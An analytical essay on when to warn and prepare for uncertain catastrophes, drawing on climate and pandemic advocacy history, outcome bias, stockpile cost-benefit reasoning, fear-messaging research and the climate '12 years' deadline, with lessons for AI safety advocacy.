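# Timing lessons from climate and pandemic advocacy for AI safety

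## Early and late errors, and how to judge them

People who expect a disaster but do not know its date must decide when to warn others, when to prepare and when to change their plans. Climate advocates and pandemic preparedness specialists have faced this problem for decades, and people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now face it too. They can sound the alarm too soon and lose money or credibility, or wait for proof and run out of time to prepare. In practice most organisations wait. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, tell company leaders that a credible warning with uncertain timing will most likely produce no action.

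Climate and pandemic advocates have left a long record of choices about timing, and AI safety could learn from it. Judging those choices takes some care, because a reasonable choice can still turn out badly.

### Who is warning, and of what

Climate advocates are the scientists, campaigners and organisations that want governments and companies to limit global warming. They mainly ask for mitigation, which in climate policy means reducing the cause of the harm by cutting emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. Adaptation means reducing the damage from the warming that still occurs, for instance by building sea walls.

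Epidemiologists, health officials and economists who work on pandemic preparedness want governments to spend money in quiet years on things they will need in a pandemic. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), asks for measures including routine testing of sewage for disease and a library of vaccines developed in advance. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts the expected worldwide losses from future pandemics at about $700 billion a year, averaged over years with and without pandemics.

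AI safety advocates are a looser group of researchers, nonprofit staff and policy specialists, some of whom work for the companies that build the technology. They want to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Some do technical research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend, others press for regulation, and some want development to slow down or stop. Much of their disagreement is about dates. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes far more capable over years, so society can see it coming. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. With a range that wide, no proposal will look well timed to everyone. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called in 2023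 for a six-month pause in AI development, critics attacked the idea as both too hasty and too late, according to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*.

### What makes a choice an error

A timing error is a poor choice, given what people knew at the time, about when to warn, prepare or change strategy. An early error is acting or raising the alarm before the evidence justifies it, and so losing money, trust or options. A late error is waiting after the evidence already justifies action. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" between the two, because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), made a stronger claim about waiting, which was that a sudden leap in AI abilities might then leave no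 way to reduce the risk at all. Early errors can happen even when the danger is real, since a government may regulate the wrong feature of a hazard and use up effort, and perhaps its best chance, on a rule that does little.

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not occur. Such a warning may still have been reasonable. Prepare Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing for people who issue disaster warnings, compares false alarms to fire insurance, which people don't consider a mistake just because their house hasn't burned down.

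People find this harder to apply than to accept. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. They had all the relevant facts that the physician had, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. The sample was small, but each student rated both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect. Baron and Hershey do accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when an observer cannot tell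 what the decision maker knew, and that observers can learn something about the odds from a run of results.

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how a late error differs from a failed forecast. On 20 February 2020, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, but cases passed that number. In Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander blames officials and journalists who treated "probably not" as "no", when even a 10% chance of a pandemic would have justified quarantine and social distancing. He does not blame the forecasters, because the forecast was hard.

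Alexander judges false alarms by the same standard. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola and cited an official American projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Tufekci had argued that the epidemic might become that bad and that the world should prepare, and Alexander thinks she was right. But Alexander was writing in April 2020, when the outcome was already clear, and the 10% is an illustration. Whether the forecasters' own 3% would have been enough to justify precautions depends on what those precautions would have cost and saved.

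### A stockpile that looks like a waste

Suppose a country keeps a stockpile of medical supplies that costs 1 unit a year and would save 100 units in a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 3% each year, the expected saving is 0.03 × 100 = 3 units a year, or 2 units after the cost, so the stockpile is worth keeping. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The country will therefore probably spend 10 units over the decade without using the stockpile, and a politician who wants to close it will seem to be right.

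Weather forecasters have a general form of this calculation. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, and advise taking precautions whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. In the example, C/L is 1/100, so the stockpile is worth buying at any yearly risk above 1%, even if the disaster is unlikely.

Ten quiet years should change the country's mind only a little. Suppose a sceptic puts the true risk at 0.5% a year, low enough that the stockpile would lose money. The chance of ten quiet years is 95% if the sceptic is right and 74% if the official figure is right, so a quiet decade favours the sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the sceptic's view a 56% chance of being right. Averaged over both views, the risk is still about 1.6% a year, so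 the country should keep the stockpile.

Much the same is true of real stockpiles. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (Balicer, Huerta and colleagues, 2005) estimated the return on stockpiling the flu drug oseltamivir in Israel. It also used a risk of 3% a year, because the previous century had seen three flu pandemics. A stock large enough to treat all patients would save the economy $2.44 for every dollar spent, and one reserved for high-risk patients would save $3.68. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the purchase paid for itself as long as pandemics came more often than once in 80 years. But the drug keeps for ten years, so at 3% a year about three such stocks in four would expire unused. The health service itself would get back only 30 cents on the dollar from treating all patients, because most of the benefit came from working days saved elsewhere in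 the economy. The choice of measure mattered as much as the odds, since giving the whole population the drug preventively throughout a pandemic returned only 38 cents on the dollar.

Whether a stockpile is worthwhile also depends on which disaster the planner has in mind. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses, cites an insurance-industry estimate that a flu outbreak on the scale of 1918 has a 0.5% to 1% chance of happening each year. In the example above, a stockpile useful only in an outbreak of that size would at best break even, unless it saved more than 100 units, which it might in such a large disaster.

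The example so far leaves out the option of waiting for the first signs of trouble and buying supplies then. Waiting saves 1 unit a year, but even if late buying were free, it would beat the stockpile only if more than two-thirds of disasters gave enough notice to get the supplies. Balicer and colleagues expected flu drugs to run short once a pandemic began. In AI safety, the debate about takeoff is partly about how much notice there would be. A slow takeoff would give some, and so might a warning shot, a limited incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Someone who expects neither has reason to act on weaker evidence. But there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a yearly rate, so for AI the calculation can only make the argument more rigorous.

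### Why quiet years teach people to wait

*The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts experiences by whether people acted early or late and whether disaster followed. In nearly all of them, people waited and nothing bad happened. Those who flee a wildfire that then changes direction have paid for a hotel and feel foolish. One reader replied that frequent false alarms rightly teach people to wait, since each is evidence that the signal is noisy. False alarms are a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but acting is still justified if the lower estimate exceeds C/L.

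Sometimes a predicted disaster doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), observes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. One critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer to Tabarrok as an example of exaggeration, although governments had since agreed the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. Any failed prophet can invoke this paradox, so using it as a defence requires separate evidence that someone prevented the disaster.

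The evidence on whether false alarms reduce public trust is mixed. Prepare Center reports that people take fewer precautions over time when a high share of warnings are false alarms, but that one false alarm usually does little harm if people understand why it happened. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action in response to tornado warnings. This may be partly because residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. These findings transfer only loosely to climate and AI warnings, because acting on those takes years of effort rather than an hour in the basement.

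Critics of precaution say that early errors are common. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged cases of regulators acting on a danger that did not exist. They counted a case only if an authority had imposed measures and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that there was no risk. Four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Four in 88 is not the rate at which early action goes wrong, because Hansen and Tickner favour precaution and their test excludes real but minor risks on which governments overspent.

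One of the four is the American swine flu programme of 1976. A new flu strain resembling that of 1918 had infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and every earlier new strain that experts knew of had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, a few died as a result, and the epidemic never came. Preparing was reasonable given what officials knew. Vaccinating everyone at once is harder to defend, and if there was an early error, it was in that decision rather than in the warning. One adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of an epidemic appeared. The head of the disease control agency thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly debated the idea.

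Late errors can have a motive behind them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that calls for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985, and they fear the same could happen with AI.

### Four candidate errors

Four habits from climate and pandemic policy look like timing errors that AI safety might repeat. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a Climate x AI essay by a writer who has spent most of their career in climate work, describes three of them.

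One error is tying urgency to a date. Urgency framing is how advocates tell an audience how soon and how strongly it must act, and deadline rhetoric is the claim that action after a stated date will be too late. Climate deadlines often rest on a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit before a given level of warming becomes likely. These deadlines are hard to reconcile with overshoot, in which warming passes a temperature limit and later falls back below it. When a date passes without an obvious catastrophe, people may mistake a sound warning for a false alarm.

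Another possible late error is treating adaptation as surrender. Advocates who do this worry about moral hazard, the idea that protection against a harm weakens the will to prevent it. If that worry is mistaken, discouraging adaptation delays protection for everyone who will need it.

Preparedness can also lapse after a false alarm or a crisis. Public health specialists describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which spending rises after an outbreak and falls when fear fades. Dinerstein reports in *We Were Warned. We Still Failed* that by the time COVID-19 arrived, the American national stockpile held 35 million ageing N95 masks against a need of 3.5 billion.

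The last is relying on a crisis to bring action. Advocates who do so are hoping for a policy window, a short period in which a measure that was politically impossible can pass. Climate x AI doubts that crises bring action on their own, and notes that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 brought change in proportion to the problem. In the terms of the stockpile example, relying on a crisis means deciding to wait, which makes sense only if notice is likely to come and somebody is likely to use it.

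## How climate advocates changed their account of urgency, 1988–2026

Climate advocates have changed their account of why people must act soon about four times since 1988. They began with a scientific finding, then argued for precaution, warned of catastrophe, and declared an emergency. Now they talk more about fractions of a degree of warming, health and household bills. Public attention usually rose quickly after a new and more alarming message. Laws followed less often, and when they did, the message was only one of the reasons.

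### A warning in a heat wave

On 23 June 1988, during a drought across much of the United States, the NASA climatologist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. In his testimony, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (1988), he said that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, that scientists could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to make summer heat waves more likely. He estimated that any given Washington summer in the 1990s would have a 55% to 70% chance of being as hot as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980. He also told the senators that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect.

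Part of the urgency came from the staging. According to the climate news site Grist, Senate aides had tried to choose a hot day, and 15 television cameras were in the room as Hansen wiped sweat from his brow. Press coverage also strengthened his claim. Hansen was 99% confident that the warming was a real trend and not a chance fluctuation, but the Associated Press reported that he saw only a 1% chance of being wrong in blaming the warming on man-made gases.

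Some climate scientists thought at the time that Hansen had gone too far in naming the cause. But he was not wrong to warn when he did, because even someone who gave the greenhouse explanation only an even chance of being right had reason to start on cheap measures, just as a country with a 3% yearly risk should keep its stockpile.

The response was fast. According to Columbia Magazine, there were headlines around the world, members of Congress introduced bills within weeks, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to mobilise other countries against global warming. None of the bills became a law limiting carbon dioxide.

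Diplomats negotiating climate treaties in the 1990s needed an account of urgency that governments could sign while scientists were still arguing about the details, so they chose precaution. Under the United Nations climate convention of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. President George H. W. Bush signed it after American negotiators had kept binding emission limits out of the text. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Five months before diplomats agreed on the protocol, the Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any such treaty that did not also limit developing countries' emissions.

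### Catastrophe, Copenhagen and the Senate

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, advocates turned to images of disaster. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film by former vice-president Al Gore, showed hurricanes, melting ice and Manhattan under water. The next year, Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's panel of climate scientists. By 2008 both American presidential candidates supported a cap-and-trade law, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

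In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen to agree on a successor to Kyoto but left with a short accord that contained no binding limits. Climate x AI puts part of the blame on China, which had refused binding targets for years. In the US, the House of Representatives had passed a cap-and-trade bill that June by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate's leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

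American concern about warming fell between 2008 and 2010, but not necessarily because the disaster imagery had put people off. Unemployment was close to 10% by then, and somebody had published climate scientists' hacked emails a few weeks before Copenhagen. The imagery had helped to win attention and perhaps a narrow majority in the House, but it could not secure the 60 of 100 Senate votes the bill needed, or China's consent. The attention did not last either. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* cites a 2014 Gallup poll in which Americans ranked climate change among the least worrying of 15 issues.

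Some researchers were already trying a calmer approach. In *Reframing climate change as a public health issue*, Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues (2010) gave 70 American adults a short essay on climate and health and asked them to mark the clear and helpful parts in green and the confusing or unhelpful parts in pink. The study was exploratory and far too small to settle anything, but it shows that the health argument was available to advocates nearly a decade before they declared an emergency.

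### The emergency wave

In August 2018 the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began a school strike for the climate. In October the IPCC published a report that newspapers summarised as leaving "12 years" to avert catastrophe, and the British protest group Extinction Rebellion held its first demonstrations. The *Guardian* changed its style guide in 2019 to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". Oxford Dictionaries made "climate emergency" its word of the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Word of the Week*. Grist reported that by 2021 "climate crisis" was 20 times as common as in 2018 and "climate emergency" 76 times as common.

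Campaigners thought the words mattered because stronger terms provoked a stronger emotional response. The Climate Reality Project, which Gore founded, complained that only 3.5% of 1,429 climate segments on the main American news networks had used "crisis" or "emergency". It cited a test in which "climate crisis" produced at least 60% more emotional response than "climate change". A stronger emotional response does not necessarily mean more support for a policy, and the theory had critics from the start. One was Matthew Nisbet, a co-author of the 2010 health study, whose essay *The Trouble With Climate Emergency Journalism* (2019) disagreed with journalists who held up the *Guardian* as a model.

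The strongest evidence that alarm works is the protest and legislation that followed. Millions of people, many of them still at school, joined climate strikes in 2019. The British Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May that year, days after Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London. In June it made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. The European Union wrote the same target into law in 2021. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 became the largest US climate law. In *The climate emergency*, Hayes (2021) criticises emergency rhetoric but still gives it part of the credit for political action, "or at least talk of" it. According to Climate x AI, things began to shift when the cause spread beyond scientists and experts to school strikes, divestment campaigns and lawsuits.

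It is hard to say how much of this legislation the movement caused. The British government asked its official advisers about a net zero target in October 2018 because of the IPCC report, before Extinction Rebellion's first protest. The American law passed the Senate on a tie-breaking vote, so it depended on a few election results. The protests probably sped up laws that some officials already wanted, which the campaigns before 2010 had not managed to do in the Senate.

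Hayes also feared that emergencies would lead governments to suspend normal politics or try risky fixes, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. By 2021, about 2,000 cities, councils and countries had declared a climate emergency. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* describes a study of 300 local government declarations, which mostly signalled a change of policy and brought no emergency rule. Many declarations were therefore milder than critics feared or the word "emergency" implies.

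### Fractions of a degree, health and bills

Advocates most recently changed their account of urgency after 2024 became the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Those who had treated that limit as a cliff edge had to explain why the cause was not lost. According to Climate x AI, they hastily rebuilt their message around the idea that "every fraction of a degree matters". The geographer Mike Hulme had already proposed something similar in a newspaper column (Hulme, 2023), replacing the cliff edge with a gradient on which each additional 0.1°C adds to some risks and each 0.1°C avoided reduces them.

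Advocates also talk more about everyday life. The Climate x AI essay gives the example of a hot summer that cut days off a daughter's school year in the Netherlands, and expresses regret that the movement spent years treating talk of such matters as less important. Research on health messages gives some support for this approach. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* reviews five experiments that compared people who read a health message about climate with people who read something unrelated or nothing. In four of them, the health message increased support for government action and climate policy.

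American Democrats named their 2022 climate law the Inflation Reduction Act and promised that it would lower energy bills. Talking about living costs may have helped to pass the law, but it didn't stop a Republican Congress from cutting short the law's tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars in July 2025.

### Does fear backfire?

Many people who work on climate believe that frightening messages make audiences give up. Climate x AI says that constant doomsday messaging produced "a lot of denial and helplessness". Experiments support a narrower claim, and the results depend on whether the outcome measured is trust, belief, sharing or action.

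The words "crisis" and "emergency" have little effect by themselves. In *Upping the ante?* (2021), Feldman and Hart showed invented news tweets to 2,333 people (New Statesman, 2021). The tweets used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and reported climate impacts, responses to them, or both. The choice of term had no effect on fear, hope, support for policy, intended political action or the belief that people can solve the problem together. The one effect, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), was that "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. The tweets' subject mattered more, since those about impacts increased fear and weakened people's belief that action could work.

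Tweets are short, and people may have stopped noticing the words by 2020, when the experiment took place, so the result does not rule out an effect from years of exposure. Feldman and Hart did not find that alarmist phrasing makes people less engaged, contrary to Hoffman (2021), *New Report Reveals Media’s Climate Alarmism Irks Readers*. Hung and Bayrak (2020), *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, surveyed 1,892 people in Taiwan and also found similar reactions to "crisis" and "change" overall, with some backlash in particular subgroups.

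Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of frightening content, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises and messages, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a gloomy account of climate impacts, designed to arouse negative emotions. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a dull number-checking task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

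The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share a separate fact, about eating less meat and dairy, by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten messages. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees planted, and it lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change started below about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Average belief was 85.7, so this drop in support hardly shows in the overall results. No message raised belief or policy support by much; the largest gains were 2.3 and 2.6 points, respectively.

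The tree-planting result is the best evidence that fear reduces effortful action, but the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so participants may have just lost patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, five exercises appeared to increase planting, though the gloomy message was not one of them.

A follow-up, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025), tested the same 11 exercises with 3,055 people in six countries. Participants chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds to earn a larger donation, so the effort took no extra time. Half the donations went to a climate charity and half to a food charity. After the gloomy message, people chose effort for the climate about 3 percentage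 points more often, relative to the food charity, than the control group did.

That is weak evidence that fear motivates action, but it counts against the idea that fear paralyses people. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 3.6%, which is not very impressive given that Cutler and colleagues tested 11 exercises and didn't correct for the number of tests. The gloomy message also had no clear effect on a second measure, a model-based estimate of how much each person discounted a donation for the effort it took. The analysis left out almost half of the people who reached the task, mostly because they had missed too many rounds or misunderstood the instructions.

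*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 418 British participants in the 63-country study. More fearful people supported climate policy more, and people who felt more dread supported it less, but neither emotion predicted tree planting. These findings are less decisive than the title suggests. They are correlations, and the survey asked people at the end how they felt in general, not how they felt about the climate. Fear and dread are also hard to tell apart in a one-word question. Ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support.

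O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a mock social media feed containing ordinary and apocalyptic climate headlines. People in the control group rated the apocalyptic headlines as more manipulative (4.4 versus 3.3 on a seven-point scale). Each extra point of perceived manipulation went with a 0.13-point drop, on a five-point scale, in how often people intended to take steps such as cutting their own emissions. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that campaigners should reconsider using doom to mobilise people. But everyone in the study saw the doom headlines, so it cannot show that the headlines lowered anyone's intentions. People who already cared less about the climate may have found the headlines more manipulative.

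Other evidence mildly supports the use of alarm. In an earlier experiment on a national American sample, Feldman and Hart (2018) found that both hope and fear increased support for climate policy, though the effects depended on people's politics. Researchers at the University of Geneva combined 71 studies covering 216,000 participants and found that almost every kind of climate message had some positive effect, according to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*. The exception was messages about responsibility, which did little and might even provoke resistance, according to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*. Some of the resentment blamed on fear may therefore come from telling people that the problem is theirs to fix.

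A frightening message makes people more willing to share it and has a small and uncertain effect on what they do themselves. It can turn doubters against climate policy, but the claim that fear backfires in general is wrong. This pattern fits the history of 2019 fairly well, because the school strikers already believed in climate change and movements recruit through sharing. It also suggests why the same message was poorly suited to winning the last few votes in a divided Senate.

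### Changing the message midway

Most of these experiments test one exposure to one message, so they cannot directly measure how much it harms a movement to change its account over several years, but the history gives some indication. The changes up to 2019 mostly strengthened the message, and advocates could move from "change" to "crisis" without retracting earlier claims. After 2024, those who had presented 1.5°C as a cliff edge had to take that back. Hulme told Grist that advocates would now have to do "very significant work in reeducating and reframing" for people who had treated the limit as all that mattered.

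The hardest people to reach may be those who believed the old message most. Hulme's column cites a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which more than half agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey can't show that campaigners caused this belief, since the weather and government inaction could have caused it on their own. But the message that "every fraction of a degree" matters makes little sense to someone who thinks the outcome is settled. Some people who feel this way do want to be persuaded. In 2021 Charles McBryde, a self-described "climate doomer" with 150,000 TikTok followers, asked them to convince him that there was still something worth fighting for.

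The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes an experiment that comes close to testing a retraction. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse divided more than 1,000 Americans into three groups. One read a news article with a deadline for climate action, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the third read nothing. Both articles strengthened people's sense that they could do something about the problem. Only the deadline article increased support for political action compared with reading nothing, and it showed no sign of causing disengagement. This may mean that correcting an alarming claim preserves people's sense that they can help but loses some of their support for political action. The university does not report whether the two articles differed significantly from each other, so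 the loss could be small or nil.

Dropping warnings of a cliff edge may reduce concern very little. *Tipping points ahead?* compared descriptions of climate change as a steady process with descriptions that included sudden shifts, in a study of 381 people. Readers thought climate change equally catastrophic either way, and mostly saw it as a slow, chronic danger. If that is typical, advocates who spoke of cliffs risked their credibility for very little extra alarm.

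Changing the tone alone doesn't achieve much either. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate Report”* tested different versions of a scientific report subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth", including some that put more emphasis on what people can do. Attitudes and intentions barely changed, apart from modest gains among Democrats. Changing the subject seems to work better when the new subject is a local harm. In *Their Economy and Our Health*, Americans responded more strongly to health effects than to economic ones when the harm was in the United States. When it was in Indonesia, the economic message worked better, and the health message risked a backlash among people already dismissive of climate change.

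A message is also easier to revise if advocates were candid about its limits. Hansen told the Senate in 1988 that the signal was "just beginning to emerge" and that no single drought proved anything. Years later, when scientists learned to estimate how much warming had contributed to a particular heat wave, they could report their estimates without contradicting him.

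## Climate deadlines and what happened when they passed

Advocates after Hansen often said that action after a certain year would be too late, a claim he didn't make to the Senate. Their best-known date is 2030, which comes from headlines in October 2018 saying the world had "12 years" to act. Diplomats and scientists had expressed a gradual risk as a temperature limit, then as a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions, and finally as a number of years. No scientist had found that a disaster would begin in 2030. Critics warned at the time that such deadlines would do harm once they passed, and some of the deadlines have now passed.

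### From danger to a date

In the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but they didn't define "dangerous". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this undefined danger came to be expressed as a deadline. Experts considered measuring the danger by greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat or sea level, and came to prefer global average temperature. From the mid-1990s they increasingly took 2°C above pre-industrial levels as the limit. The 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal, and after the IPCC's 2018 report on that goal, many campaigners treated 1.5°C as the limit of safe warming.

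Climate scientists found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Each temperature limit therefore corresponds to a fixed total of emissions, and subtracting past emissions from that total leaves the remaining carbon budget. Dividing the budget by one year's emissions gives the number of years it would last at that rate.

*Special Report* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report, estimated that people were emitting about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It also estimated that, from the start of 2018, they could emit another 420 billion tonnes and keep a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming, or 580 billion for a 50% chance.

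420 ÷ 42 = 10 years

580 ÷ 42 ≈ 14 years

If emissions stayed constant, the carbon budget would run out around the beginning of 2028 or towards the end of 2031, depending on the calculation. The twelve-year figure falls between these two results, but neither gives exactly twelve years.

These sums are also less exact than they look. Under another common way of measuring global temperature, the same summary gives budgets of 570 and 770 billion tonnes, which would last about 14 and 18 years. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and other emissions could add or subtract 400 billion tonnes. That is nearly ten years of emissions, so the 420 billion tonnes might have been almost gone already or have lasted until 2037. The division also assumes that emissions stay at the 2017 rate until the budget runs out and then stop at once. If they fell in a straight line to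 zero instead, each budget would last twice as long, about 20 years for the smaller one and 28 for the larger.

The IPCC had also just made the budget much bigger. Hausfather (2018), in *Why the IPCC 1.5C report expanded the carbon budget*, calculated that the panel's previous assessment left only 120 billion tonnes at the start of 2018 for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C. That was about three years of emissions, so a countdown clock built on it would have reached zero around the end of 2020. The models behind the old budget had underestimated past emissions by about 280 billion tonnes and ran about 0.1°C warmer than climate models in general. For the new report, the IPCC used observations of past warming and emissions instead. This was good science, but the policy analyst Oliver Geden, one of Asayama's co-authors, told Hausfather that the larger budget would confirm policymakers' belief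 that it is always "five minutes to midnight".

### Where the 12 years came from

The number 12 came from elsewhere in the 2018 report, and people who have looked into it disagree about where. Asayama and colleagues trace it to the IPCC's estimate that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. That was 12 to 34 years from 2018, and headline writers used the lower number. Any forecast given as a range, including one about AI, can tempt people to report only the early end.

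Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and a lead author of the IPCC report, put the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C at about 2040 in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). The world had warmed by just over 1°C and was warming by a little more than 0.2°C per decade, so another half a degree would take about two decades. The 2030 date assumes that warming already stood at 1.2°C and was proceeding at 0.25°C per decade, so that the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. Allen considered those figures well within the range of uncertainty, but not the most likely.

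In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras give another origin for the 12-year deadline, the IPCC's scenarios with little or no overshoot. In these, carbon dioxide emissions fall to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The year 2030 is a milestone on that path. Allen objected to reading it as 12 years in which to act, because the scenarios required immediate action, and even that did not guarantee success.

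| Calculation in the 2018 report | Years from 2018 | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon budget divided by yearly emissions | 10 or 14 | The budget runs out, if emissions have stayed level |
| Warming at its current rate | 12 to 34 | Average warming reaches 1.5°C |
| Emission paths with little or no overshoot | 12 | Emissions are about 45% below their 2010 level |

None of these describes a catastrophe in 2030. The IPCC published its ranges and uncertainties the same day as the headlines, so anyone who promised a catastrophe in 2030 was wrong given what people knew at the time. It was accurate to say that emissions had to fall by about half by 2030 to keep warming near 1.5°C.

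### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues think deadlines are dangerous as well as inaccurate, and they give several reasons, which are not equally strong.

Asayama and colleagues argue that a deadline tempts governments to extend it instead of cutting emissions. A government can add decades to the deadline by letting temperature pass 1.5°C and counting the carbon budget only up to when it comes back down. Governments could also spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to hold the temperature steady while emissions continue, but they would then have to keep spraying until somebody removed the carbon. Asayama and colleagues compare this to borrowing, and cite psychological research in which people who were short of something neglected the cost of their loans. That research is weak evidence about how governments negotiating a treaty would behave, but scenario builders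 were already extending the deadline in 2018. Hausfather found that virtually all the scenarios for 1.5°C exceeded the carbon budget and made up for it by removing 400 to 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide later, and that some let warming reach 1.8°C by the middle of the century.

A countdown may also reduce climate policy to a single number, so that governments approve whatever meets it and neglect justice or sustainability. For example, some IPCC scenarios devote up to 6 million square kilometres, nearly twice the area of India, to energy crops, which Allen and colleagues warned might compete with food. The danger is real, but a temperature target or a carbon budget would create it even without a date.

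Asayama and colleagues, like Hayes, feared that declared emergencies would become a pretext for solar geoengineering or authoritarian government. That fear now looks like the weakest part of their case, because most local declarations turned out to be mild.

The paper's most relevant argument for timing is that missed deadlines can damage credibility. A deadline suggests that severe damage will begin abruptly on that date, but most damage from climate change arrives gradually or intermittently. When the date passes without an abrupt change, people may dismiss the next warning and trust climate science less. Hulme, who co-wrote the paper, argued more strongly in the 2023 column that the public will believe in only so many "moments of decision".

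Hulme's claim that there are no decisive cliff edges is too strong. According to Allen and colleagues, warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99% at 2°C, so a reef may well have something like a cliff edge. They also report that warming somewhere between those levels could trigger the irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet or make parts of the Antarctic ice sheet unstable. But nobody knows these thresholds precisely, they differ from one system to another, and none is tied to a particular year.

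Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the "12 years" slogan openly, because its silence looked like agreement. Allen did so, but noted that opponents of climate action use such corrections to dismiss the whole issue. He also worried about what the striking teenagers would think in 2030, when another quarter of a degree of warming would not feel like Armageddon to most of them.

### What the deadline got right

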